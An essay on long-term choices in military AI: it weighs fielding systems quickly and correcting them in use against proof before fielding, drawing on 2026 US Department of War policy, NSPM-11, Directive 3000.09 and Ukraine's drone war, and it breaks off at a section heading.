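# Controllable or brittle: long-term choices in military artificial intelligence

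## The decision in front of defence planners and the terms it is argued in

Military artificial intelligence is the use of machine learning by armed forces, for tasks ranging from sorting satellite images to guiding weapons. In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that engineers write. The United States, Britain, China, Israel, Ukraine and other states are building machine learning into targeting, planning, command and weapons. The United States has published the most about how it does this.

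Planners who buy military AI systems have to reconcile two timescales. Aircraft, ships, command networks and the organisations around them commonly serve for ten to thirty years, while the learned model at the centre of a new system may serve for a few months. In January 2026 the US Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, told its commanders in a strategy memorandum that they "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". It wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made that speed a main criterion for future purchases. The order chiefly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI, which a few commercial laboratories build and update.

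*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on the department's plan for a new four-star headquarters for drones and robots. The command is to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, and the armed services are to receive directions on career fields for robotics well before that. A laboratory can replace a model in weeks, but replacing a headquarters or a career field takes much longer. Planners are therefore choosing the interfaces, contracts, training and tactics that will surround a model that does not exist yet.

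### How a learned model differs from written software

The older method of building software to find tanks in aerial photographs is for a programmer to write rules. These might tell the software to look for a shape of a certain length, check whether it is warmer than the ground, and check for a straight line that could be a gun barrel. Anyone who reads code can find a rule, dispute it and change it. Military decision aids of the 1970s relied on complex decision trees of this kind. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers have since moved from writing rules by hand to training on data.

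To train a model to recognise tanks, people collect photographs and label the ones that contain a tank. Engineers set up a network of simple arithmetic operations whose output depends on a long list of numbers, the weights, which are random at first. The program computes an answer for a photograph, measures how far the answer is from the label, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this thousands or millions of times. In notation, the model is a function f(x, θ), where x is the photograph and θ is the list of weights, and training searches for a θ that makes the average error over the collected photographs small.

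The finished product is a list of weights, run by a short program that does little more than multiply and add. Nearly the same program would run a model that finds tumours in X-rays. Everything specific to tanks is in the weights, which may number in the millions or, in a frontier model, many billions. Each weight contributes to many different answers, and none represents a turret on its own, so nobody can work out the model's rules just by reading the code or the weights. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside such a network, but they cannot yet extract a complete list of rules from it.

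Assessors find out what a learned model does mainly by trying it, so they rely heavily on test and evaluation, the systematic collection and judgement of evidence about how a system behaves. To remove an error, engineers usually have to train the model further, which can change answers that were previously right.

Training on collected examples also explains brittleness, which means performing well in familiar conditions but failing suddenly when conditions change or an opponent interferes. Training reduces errors on those examples but doesn't directly constrain how the system handles inputs unlike them. Wood and colleagues illustrate how narrow a collection can be with the Cheongeom, an anti-tank missile made by the South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace. Its recognition software was trained on more than 800,000 image frames. At ordinary film and computer frame rates, that is between 3.7 and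 9.25 hours of footage, and they doubt this is enough for a weapon. The comparison is rough, as they partly acknowledge, because engineers probably picked the frames with care, and the variety of scenes matters more than the running time. Still, a buyer can learn very little from the number of frames alone.

### Four uses, and what failure means in each

Wood and colleagues complain that people argue about military "AI" as if it were one thing, even though an objection to one kind of system often does not apply to another. Four uses matter here, and they fail in different ways.

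A recognition model labels what appears in a video frame, a thermal image or a radar return. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, explains that the computer compares arrays of pixels with learned statistical patterns and produces a probability. The model can miss an object or label it wrongly, and how often this happens depends heavily on the surroundings. Ramos contrasts the open sky, where there is little to confuse with an aircraft, with a war-torn street full of rubble, burnt-out vehicles and people who are deliberately hiding. Milder changes in surroundings can also cause errors. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on Houston to identify flooded buildings from above, which would not necessarily work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. Operators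 do not always notice such a decline in performance.

A decision-support system analyses information and recommends targets, plans or actions to a person. The best-known case is Lavender, a system of the Israel Defense Forces. According to Wood and colleagues, who rely on journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, Lavender gives individuals a risk score based on patterns of phone calls, social media connections and changes of residence, and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action. A wrong score does harm only if someone accepts it, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking, makes that more likely. Haste does too. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be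 enough to keep control when software shortens the time to intervene. Some wrong advice is never discovered. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) considers a government that strikes first because software has interpreted an adversary's troop movements as preparation for attack. Afterwards it is almost impossible to show that the interpretation was wrong.

An agentic system is a model with tools and memory that pursues a goal through many steps without instructions for each. The Department of War's Agent Network project is to develop such agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the sequence from finding a target to striking it. An error in one step can affect later ones. For example, an agent might misread a supply report, plan a convoy route based on it, and then move drones to protect the route. Each step follows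 sensibly from the one before, so an officer who checks only the final order to the drones will find nothing wrong with it. The rules for this use are also the least settled. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), it is unclear where such software falls among the Pentagon's categories of autonomy. The main US policy on the subject, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapons.

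An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous one engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Russia's V2U, a loitering munition that it deployed in February 2025, can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator. The boundary depends on orders as much as on engineering, because a force could own a weapon capable of attacking by itself but require an operator to make the final decision. Just Security cites the Altius drones of the American firm Anduril, which can recognise and track targets by themselves but leave the final decision to an operator, according to a 2023 interview with the firm's chief executive.

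The characteristic failure of such a weapon is an unintended engagement. The directive's 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines this as a use of force that damages persons or objects the operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage. Human Rights Watch (2023) observes that the 2023 version repeats the earlier list of possible causes, which includes human error, jamming, spoofing and decoys. Better training of the model would therefore remove only some of them. Unlike in the other three uses, no person stands between the error and the harm.

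Three groups share responsibility for all this. Developers build and train the model. Users, from the drone operator to the head of government, act on what it produces. Integrators fit the model into existing equipment, procedures and staffs, tell developers what users need, and teach users what an output means. Müller and colleagues argue that integrators get too little attention because people blame failures on either "design faults" or "user error". Their example is Japanese naval cryptography in 1942. Japanese signallers repeatedly used the same codeword for a place, and American codebreakers confirmed that "AF" meant Midway by planting a false report of a water shortage there. Müller and colleagues think better integration would have given the signallers different habits. Few armed forces will train their own frontier model, so many of the choices a planner makes about military AI are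 integrators' choices.

### Reliable, robust, steerable, controllable, auditable

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gives American agencies a common vocabulary for these problems. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum and has four pillars. Adoption means bringing AI into use faster and removing barriers to it. Adaptation means fitting commercial and open-source technology from varied suppliers to military and intelligence tasks. Assurance means that systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that no company may be able to disable or materially alter them without the government's knowledge and approval. Accountability means that commanders and agency heads remain answerable for lawful use.

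Four properties fall under assurance. Reliability is the ability of a system "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it works towards the objectives people set for it. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and its results, and to "take corrective action as needed".

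A system can have any one of these properties without the others, though people tend to treat them as the same in ordinary speech. For example, a drone might use a camera and a learned model to search for tanks, and attack what it finds. Suppose the army requires it to find nine out of ten tanks over dry grassland in daylight.

A drone that meets this figure on every flight is reliable, even if it finds almost nothing in snow, its crew cannot switch it to artillery targets, and nobody can call it back because it flies without a radio link. A drone can also be only robust, because the definition of robustness requires a steady level of performance but not the level the army needs. A drone that finds five tanks in ten on grassland, in snow and in smoke is robust, but it falls short of the army's requirement in all three conditions.

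A third drone is steerable because its crew can change the model's objectives before launch, so that it attacks artillery and not tanks. It has none of the other three properties if it overlooks most of the guns in good weather, misses nearly all of them in snow, and cuts its link at take-off. A fourth drone has a poor model that nobody can redirect, but it is controllable because it has live video and a working abort command. The crew can call it off when they see it closing in on a tractor, so it may well be the best of the four to use near a village. This control depends on the crew's attention, and the army can remove it without changing the drone by giving the same crew forty drones to watch.

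NSPM-11 does not define auditability, which is the ability of someone other than the builder to reconstruct what a system did, on which data, in which version and on whose authority. The Pentagon's 2023 directive already requires a weapon's technologies and data sources to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". NSPM-11 ordered an update of that directive within 90 days, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. Suppose the crew of the drone discussed earlier are too slow to abort and it hits the tractor. Investigators will want to know which version of the model was on board, what images it had learned from and who cleared it for that area. If the drone kept no record, or the supplier has since overwritten the version, they cannot find out, even if the abort command worked well. Monthly replacement makes this harder, since the model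 at fault may be out of service before an inquiry opens.

### Four kinds of lock-in

Lock-in occurs when a force tolerates a known flaw in a system, supplier or practice because the switching cost is too high. The switching cost is everything the force must spend or give up to make the change, including retraining and lost capability.

Technical lock-in arises when other equipment depends on one system's interfaces and data formats. Contractual lock-in arises when a supplier holds the rights, data or access that anyone else would need to maintain or replace the system. Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, writes in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that Washington is a customer of a technology it "cannot easily walk away from". Organisational lock-in arises when headquarters, careers and budgets depend on a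 system's survival, as they may once robotics has its own command. Doctrinal lock-in arises when tactics and plans assume the system will be used. The Department of War's strategy leads in that direction with its instruction to redesign workflows as if current AI had existed when people first designed them.

A force that replaces its model every month can still be stuck with its contracts, its organisation and its tactics.

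### Five positions and four questions

Planners, officers, engineers, companies and critics hold five positions on what to do. Some would field systems quickly and correct them in use. Others want proof before fielding, often through an assurance case, a structured argument that links claims to evidence. Many engineers prefer to build limits outside the model, for instance through run-time assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor overrides a complex controller when the controller is about to cross a safety limit. A fourth group treats control as a question of who has the right to restrict, alter or switch off a model that soldiers depend on, which the American government and one of its suppliers have publicly disputed. Others would keep machine learning out of certain tasks altogether.

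These positions reflect different values, but they also rest on different beliefs about four questions of fact. The first is whether engineers can repair weaknesses in learned models after fielding. Fielding first makes sense only if they usually can. The second is whether testing can keep up with systems that change every month. If it cannot, proof before fielding applies only to a version that is no longer in use. The third is whether people can supervise machines at operational speed, which is necessary for any scheme that relies on a human veto. The fourth is whether a force can change course once it has committed. The case for haste is much stronger if it can do so easily, so that an early mistake is soon corrected, than if the mistake stays in service for thirty years.

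## The case for fielding quickly and correcting in use

The fullest official case for fielding AI quickly is the strategy memorandum that Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, signed on 9 January 2026. Hegseth describes military AI as a race that will last for the foreseeable future, and expects the side that learns faster to win. He concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Department of War does not define alignment, which usually means the fit between what an AI system does and what people want from it.

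Supporters of early fielding argue that testers can look only for failures they have thought of, and that others emerge in battle. An enemy may jam a signal, for example, or soldiers may use a tool in a way its builders never imagined. A force that fields a system early finds these problems sooner and can correct them while a slower rival is still planning its tests. They add that during a delay, soldiers die whom the system would have saved.

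A small sum shows when this trade pays. Suppose a new drone would save five soldiers a month and testing it takes three months. Testing then costs 15 lives. Suppose also that there is an even chance of a serious flaw that the tests would catch, and that the flaw would kill four people a month, soldiers or civilians. If crews notice and fix it within two months, skipping the tests costs 0.5 × 4 × 2 = 4 lives on average, and fielding first is better. If the flaw survives for two years, skipping the tests costs 48 lives, and testing first is better. In general, fielding first saves lives when

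b × T > p × h × D

where b is the number of lives the system saves each month, T the months of testing, p the chance of a flaw, h the deaths it causes each month, and D the months until users have noticed and corrected it. The sum treats all deaths alike, and an average hides rare disasters. But it does show what the advocates of haste need. War makes b large, and D is small if soldiers can see errors and engineers can fix them quickly.

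### Deadlines, waivers and money

Hegseth gave much of the work to the Chief Digital and AI Office, the Pentagon's central AI organisation. It must agree a schedule with suppliers that meets the 30-day deadline for new frontier models, which leaves little time to test each version. It must also measure how fast the main projects deploy and how long their improvement cycles take, and report to the deputy secretary every month.

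A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, including the department's own rules on testing, certification and contracting. The directive on autonomous weapons is one of those internal rules, so the board can apparently waive it too, at least on paper. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said that such barriers are "now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". On this view, a procedure that delays a working tool by six months endangers soldiers just as a fault in the tool would.

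Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, pointed out to WashingtonExec (2026) that the memorandum mentions no compensating controls, or substitute safeguards, for the rules it lets the board waive. For example, a board that waives a three-month trial of a planning tool might limit the tool to exercises for those three months and have an officer check a sample of its plans.

The Chief Digital and AI Office will track how much people use each AI system and how it affects missions, and the department will rely mainly on those figures to decide what to fund and what to drop. Effects on missions are worth measuring, though measuring them is hard. Usage is easy to count, but it is a poor guide to quality because people also use tools they trust too much. The department will also review the funding of exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI, which gives units another reason to use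 it regardless of what they think of it.

Seven "pace-setting projects" are to show the rest of the department how to work this way.

| Project | Area | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Elite units and technology firms look for new ways to fight with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | AI agents for battle management and decision support |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Better simulations, with feedback from developers and operations |
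| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Deterrence through changing pressure instead of fixed postures |
| GenAI.mil | Administration and general use | Leading AI models for three million military and civilian staff |
| Enterprise Agents | Administration and general use | A standard method for building agents that do office work |

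Each project has a single accountable leader and had six months, until 9 July 2026, to hold a first demonstration with its intended users. Every military department, combatant command and defence agency also had to name at least three follow-on projects of its own. The Chief Digital and AI Office ranks them by speed and impact. The same pace therefore applies to software that drafts letters and to agents that help plan strikes, although their errors do very different harm.

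To counter lock-in, Hegseth also requires managers who buy AI to enforce modular open architectures, which are designs with published interfaces that let the force replace one part without the original contractor. A drone might pass its camera images to the recognition model in one published format and receive a list of objects in another. Any firm could then supply a better model, and a poor early choice would do little lasting damage. Contracts must also allow "any lawful use" of a model, so that a supplier's own policies do not restrict the force. These measures address technical lock-in and part of contractual lock-in, but not organisational or doctrinal lock-in.

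### What Ukraine's drone war supports

Ukraine provides the best evidence for correction in use. *Innovation Under Fire* (Phachulia, 2026) describes how development cycles that typically take years have shrunk there to weeks or even days. According to the think tank CEPA, Samuel Bendett of the American research organisation CNA concluded that Russia and Ukraine were developing new drones, and defences against them, on a cycle of two weeks to three months. Production has also grown. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022. In 2025 more than 500 companies were making first-person-view drones, small craft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, at a rate of 4.5 million a year. Ukrainian forces used more than 200,000 drones a month that year.

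Sweijs, Tenenbaum and Feldhusen (2026), in *Lessons from the Jungle for the Zoo*, explain how Ukraine's institutions behind the front keep up with the fighting. They met 28 officers, officials, engineers and fundraisers in Kyiv in the autumn of 2025. NATO's stock-number certification typically takes two to three years, but Ukrainian companies get it in two to three months on average. One training centre rewrote its courses in four days after learning of new Russian jamming methods. Drone crews upload video of their strikes, an AI-assisted team checks each hit, and the crews exchange the points they earn for new equipment. Like Hegseth's metrics, this scheme ties resources to results, but it counts verified hits, which are a much closer measure of military value than usage. Ukraine also sped up certification rather than waiving it.

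In *Time Domain*, Honcharuk (2026) draws on this experience to argue that a unit that updates its technology and tactics every six weeks will outperform one that does so once a year, even with fewer people and weapons. Honcharuk was Ukraine's prime minister from 2019 to 2020 and chairs a company that sells autonomous military systems. He judges a decision by how much time it gains before the enemy finds an answer. He reports that the Unmanned Systems Forces, Ukraine's separate branch for drones, make up roughly 2% of the defence forces and inflict more than 30% of enemy losses. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quick adaptation, because a branch equipped with the war's most effective weapon would probably do well at any speed of change.

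The contest over long-range attack drones is better evidence, since it shows a loss and a recovery. Ukraine relied heavily on gun teams in pickup trucks to shoot down Russia's propeller-driven drones, which cruise at about 185 km/h. Its commander-in-chief credited those teams with around 40% of all drone interceptions. Russia then introduced a jet-powered version that flies at 300–600 km/h, too fast for the gun teams. *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026) reports that Ukraine was stopping only 50–60% of the jets early in the summer of 2026. A few months later the Ukrainian General Staff reported that, by its own count, the rate was 77.4%. Laboratory tests could not have shown Ukraine in advance which of its defences Russia would outrun.

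Combat can also expose flaws in how systems fit together. Ukraine's Patriot air-defence batteries arrived in April 2023 without Link 16, a NATO data link that fighters and ground units can share, because nobody expected them to work alongside F-16s. When the fighters arrived, neither they nor the ground units at first used protocols for telling friend from foe. Sweijs and colleagues find no confirmed case of Ukraine shooting down its own F-16, but they consider the gap a critical vulnerability. Ukraine signed the licences to connect the systems in June 2025, at least nine months after the jets began flying combat missions. Operational use exposed the flaw, as advocates of haste would expect, but the repair took much longer than a drone cycle because it involved several systems and needed foreign licences.

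Rapid correction can also weaken control. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link just before a Ukrainian drone reaches its target. One Ukrainian remedy is software that locks onto the pixels of a target the operator has already approved, so that the drone can finish its attack alone. This produces more hits, but the pilot can no longer abort once the link fails. Another remedy is to connect drone and pilot by optical fibre, which jammers cannot affect. The pilot can still abort, but the fibre limits range, altitude and manoeuvre. A crew notices a missed tank the same day, whereas it may take months before anyone regrets being unable to abort an attack. Corrections made in combat therefore tend to favour what helps in the next battle.

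Ukraine's speed also depends on conditions that many other uses of AI lack. A drone crew usually sees on video whether it hit, so D in the sum above is short. The drones are cheap and don't last long, so a flawed version soon disappears. If a decision-support system misreads an enemy's intentions, people may never discover the error, and D could be years. Most of what Ukraine changed was also not a learned model. Sweijs and colleagues stress that few of the systems at the front are technological breakthroughs, and that what is new is the mass experimentation with existing ones. Quick changes to radios, airframes and tactics are weak evidence that engineers can correct a model just as quickly.

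Even Ukraine still depends on a supplier. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* covers a September 2026 forum in Kyiv, where a drone brigade commander warned that many strike crews could lose their effectiveness unless Ukraine works towards replacing the Starlink satellite network. His brigade can change its drones far more easily than the communications they all rely on.

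### A command for autonomous warfare

Hegseth wants the armed forces to be organised so that they can adapt. On 30 September 2026 he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters for drones and robots, and said the lesson of Ukraine is that a force needs "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt". Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command will have "service-like authorities", which are powers like those the Army and Navy hold over their own forces. It is meant to join purchasing to operations, so that soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs can revise equipment together. It would be the twelfth US combatant command, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*. Each service will set up its own component, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss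 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

A temporary team called Project Agincourt has to meet the October 2027 deadline for initial capability. Its leaders planned to consult Congress about the new powers by the end of 2026 and to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. If Congress does not legislate, Vincent reports, they expect the defence secretary to delegate powers he already has. That would be quicker, and a later secretary could presumably reverse it more easily than a statute. The money involved will make any reversal harder. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, puts the Pentagon's budget request for drones and counter-drone technology at $74 billion, part of an attempt to triple spending on autonomous warfare.

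A separate organisation may speed up adaptation, but this is less clear than Hegseth's announcement implies. Most of the senior Ukrainian officers Honcharuk knew wanted drones in the existing branches rather than in a separate one. He thinks the results have proved them wrong. But Sweijs and colleagues attribute 60–70% of combat losses to strike drones, about twice the share of enemy losses that Honcharuk credits to the separate branch. The two figures come from different counts and may not cover the same losses, but they suggest that drone crews in ordinary brigades do much of the damage. The American plan may allow for this by giving each service a component, although it also adds another headquarters for the Pentagon to coordinate.

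### Is it a race?

The evidence for a race is strong in Ukraine, where each side's improvements visibly kill people on the other. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia began developing autonomous guidance in 2023 and on 2 December 2026 struck Kyiv with drones that use it. Analysts she cites believe that Russia flies some of its jet drones by day, when they are less effective, to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks. If the analysts are right, Russia is accepting losses now to learn faster, a stark form of Hegseth's strategy.

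Hegseth's memorandum names no opponent, but the long-term rival in most American planning is China. Chinese leaders expect AI to transform war. Their 2019 defence white paper described "intelligentised" warfare as approaching, and Xi Jinping called in 2022 for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University examined nearly 350 AI-related equipment contracts that the Chinese military and state arms companies had awarded in 2020. They estimated that the military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on such systems. China is plainly competing, though the contracts don't show how well the equipment works.

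Chinese specialists are less confident about military AI than official slogans suggest. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Bresnick, also at Georgetown, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles by officers and other defence experts. Many of these writers thought that their military lacked good data and adequate testing. They also worried that commanders could not understand or trust what AI systems produced, and that such systems might escalate a crisis. Published articles are an imperfect guide to private opinion, since an officer who describes a weakness may be asking for a larger budget. Much of this evidence also predates the strong general-purpose models that Chinese companies now offer. Still, it counts against the view that China feels no need for caution.

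These worries can support opposite conclusions. An advocate of speed could say that China's hesitation gives the United States a chance to pull further ahead. But Hegseth himself says that the United States already leads, and a lead could give the military time for testing. He would probably answer that the lead will vanish if the department relaxes. The amount of testing the country can do without losing its lead then depends on the size of that lead, which he does not estimate.

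Being first is also different from learning fastest, and neither guarantees a lasting advantage. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue that military competition depends more on how broadly a force integrates a technology than on who fields the most advanced version first. Project Agincourt is named after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen defeated a larger French army, but as Vincent points out, France won the war.

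Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, challenged the race premise on different grounds in *Technology Roulette* (2018). He accepted that militaries would go on seeking technological superiority but denied that superiority amounts to security. He argued that complex and opaque technologies will produce accidents and interact in ways their owners did not foresee. Deterrence discourages deliberate attacks but cannot prevent accidents. A country can also suffer from its rival's mistakes, as when an engineered pathogen escapes or faulty warning software reports an attack that is not happening. The United States therefore has an interest in the safety of Chinese and Russian systems, and vice versa. Danzig wanted rivals to plan together for such failures.

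His argument is strongest for failures that cross borders or could start a war. It is much weaker for a small drone that fails to recognise a tank, since that failure mostly helps the enemy. A shared interest also does not guarantee an agreement, because each side may suspect the other of using talks to slow it down. Agreement is still possible on narrow points. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Hegseth weighs the danger of American slowness against the danger of American error, but he does not consider how American speed affects the care that others take.

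### The missed demonstrations and the price of delay

The strategy's own deadline provides an early test of its methods. Kane and Chaudhry reported on 18 August 2026 that the department had missed the July date for the first demonstrations of the pace-setting projects and had made no statement about their status. They think the demonstrations should have supplied evidence that small competing teams and rapid trials were beating central planning. The memorandum required progress reports to senior officials but not to the public, so some work may have continued without being announced. A delay of a few months would be unremarkable in an ordinary defence programme, but it matters more here because Hegseth chose these projects to prove that the department could keep such dates. Results elsewhere have been mixed. Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today*,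 reported in November that early results in the US services had in some cases fallen short of the hype.

Kane and Chaudhry support faster adoption and welcome the removal of many old rules, but object that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to judge what it adopts. On 1 May 2026 it went from one authorised supplier of frontier models on its most highly classified networks to eight, without a matching increase in evaluators, facilities or lawyers. NSPM-11 called for assurance in June, but assigned no office or money to it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a similar gap. The office that the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. Competition may make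 such gaps more likely, since pressure to keep up with rivals can reduce an institution's tolerance for deep evaluation, as Annett and Giordano (2026) warn in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

Kane and Chaudhry expect this kind of haste to defeat itself. If nobody has mapped how a model fails, its failures will surprise soldiers, who will stop trusting it and work around it. This is plausible, but the largest recent case does not fully fit it. In the American campaign against Iran in 2026, Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through a targeting platform called Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Distrust evidently did not keep staff from using it. Heavy use does not prove quality, however, and Kane and Chaudhry also warn that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates can encourage automation bias.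 Without evaluation, some users will trust a model too little and others too much, and neither group will know it.

The advocates reply that taking time to evaluate systems gets people killed. "Whoever is faster is more likely to stay alive," Maria Berlinska, who heads a Ukrainian drone-training project, told the forum in Kyiv. Hegseth has made the same point about American bureaucracy. In a speech to the National War College, transcribed in Rev's *Hegseth at National War College*, he called modernisation "a matter of life and death", then said he was repeating a speech that Donald Rumsfeld, an earlier defence secretary, gave on 10 September 2001. The department has been promising to speed up for a quarter of a century, and some of its delays have surely led to deaths without making anything safer.

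The reply is very strong for a Ukrainian brigade that loses soldiers every day, but weaker for a force at peace, where a month's delay usually causes no immediate deaths. Hegseth tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", which means using the wartime value of b in peacetime. He has a reason, since wars can start without warning and a force cannot acquire years of experience in a week. But peace also lengthens D, because no enemy is exposing the flaws. A force that fields quickly in peacetime therefore has to find its errors by other means, such as realistic exercises, records of what each system did, and evaluators with time to read them.

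## The case for proof before fielding

Supporters of proof before fielding believe that militaries should use a weapon or a targeting aid in war only after it has performed well in realistic conditions. One reason is that the deaths a fault causes are irreversible, even if engineers later repair it. Another is that commanders use only what they trust, so a system that fails badly in its first battle may stay unused long after its makers have fixed it.

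The drone in the earlier calculation, which saves five soldiers a month, shows how lost trust could lead to deaths. Suppose the army skips the tests, and there is a 50% chance that the drone has a flaw that makes it attack its own side in its first week. If it does, engineers fix the flaw within days, but commanders refuse to fly the drone for a year. The expected loss from grounding the drone is 0.5 × 5 × 12 = 30 lives, not counting the people it hit. Testing would have lost 15 lives, so it would have been the better choice even though the repair was quick.

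The year on the ground is an assumption, and the heavy use of Claude against Iran shows that soldiers do not always wait for proof. Even in that case, staff could have used test results to decide which recommendations to check most carefully.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and Marine Corps combat veteran, warned Hegseth in a letter on 12 June that if an autonomous weapon killed allied soldiers or a host country's civilians, that country might restrict American bases or overflights. An enemy would then have a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded system. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff assigned to preventing civilian harm. His warning is a forecast, but a count of deaths per month would leave out the harm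 he describes.

### How a weapon passes Directive 3000.09

The main American rule of this kind is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. A loitering munition, for example, might search an area for enemy artillery and attack any gun it recognises. Its managers must first decide whether it is autonomous or semi-autonomous. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can select a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, but not a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. This munition chooses among all the guns it finds, so it is autonomous, and senior officials must approve it twice.

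The first review comes before formal development, and must be approved by all three of the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. They also check that the munition will keep to the time and area its operators intended or, if it cannot, break off or request further input. The design must account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and protect the munition from tampering and cyberattack. The officials also require a test plan, a plan for following the Pentagon's AI ethics principles, and a preliminary legal review.

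The second review comes before fielding, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research. The officials now need results, not just plans. Testers must have assessed the munition in realistic conditions, including possible enemy attempts to defeat it. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and switch its functions on and off. Somebody must be ready to monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use that could make it fail. Lawyers must have finished their review.

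Before fielding, testers must also show that engineers can reprogram the munition quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour that appears later. The directive therefore accepts part of the case for correcting systems in use.

None of this requires a flawless weapon. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but sets no figure for those levels. For our munition, the three officials would have to decide how many mistaken attacks on tractors are acceptable to destroy a gun battery.

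The munition can fall outside its approval, and need both reviews again, if engineers substantially change its algorithms or if the army wants to use it against different targets or in a very different environment. Smaller changes still require tests to confirm that critical safety features work as before, which is a heavy burden when the weapon's model changes every month.

### Exemptions, waivers and the human role

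Four groups of weapons do not need the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships or aircraft, or staffed bases, against sudden or massed attack, and that select only objects as targets, such as missiles;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again only against objects;
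- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming electronics.

Exempt weapons still need realistic testing and legal review. Before development and again before fielding, officials must record why each one is exempt. A weapon with an autonomous mode needs senior approval even if its users normally keep that mode off, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the reviews by promising that the mode will rarely be used.

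The boundary can still be hard to find in battle. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one, or who would be responsible for an unlawful strike if they did.

In urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews, quite apart from any waiver by the Barrier Removal Board.

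The directive contains no general "human in the loop" rule requiring a person to approve each attack. Weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander might do by choosing the area, time and kind of target before launch. The United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase is deliberately flexible because the right level of judgement depends on the situation. When the Pentagon issued the 2023 text, Michael Horowitz, the official who presented it, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". A Senate panel has since approved new rules for the 2027 defence act, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

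A larger gap is that the directive generally does not cover targeting aids, because they are not weapons, even when a staff approves hundreds of their recommendations a day. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system. That would bring targeting aids under the directive, but it would also give officials far more to review.

### The revision due in September

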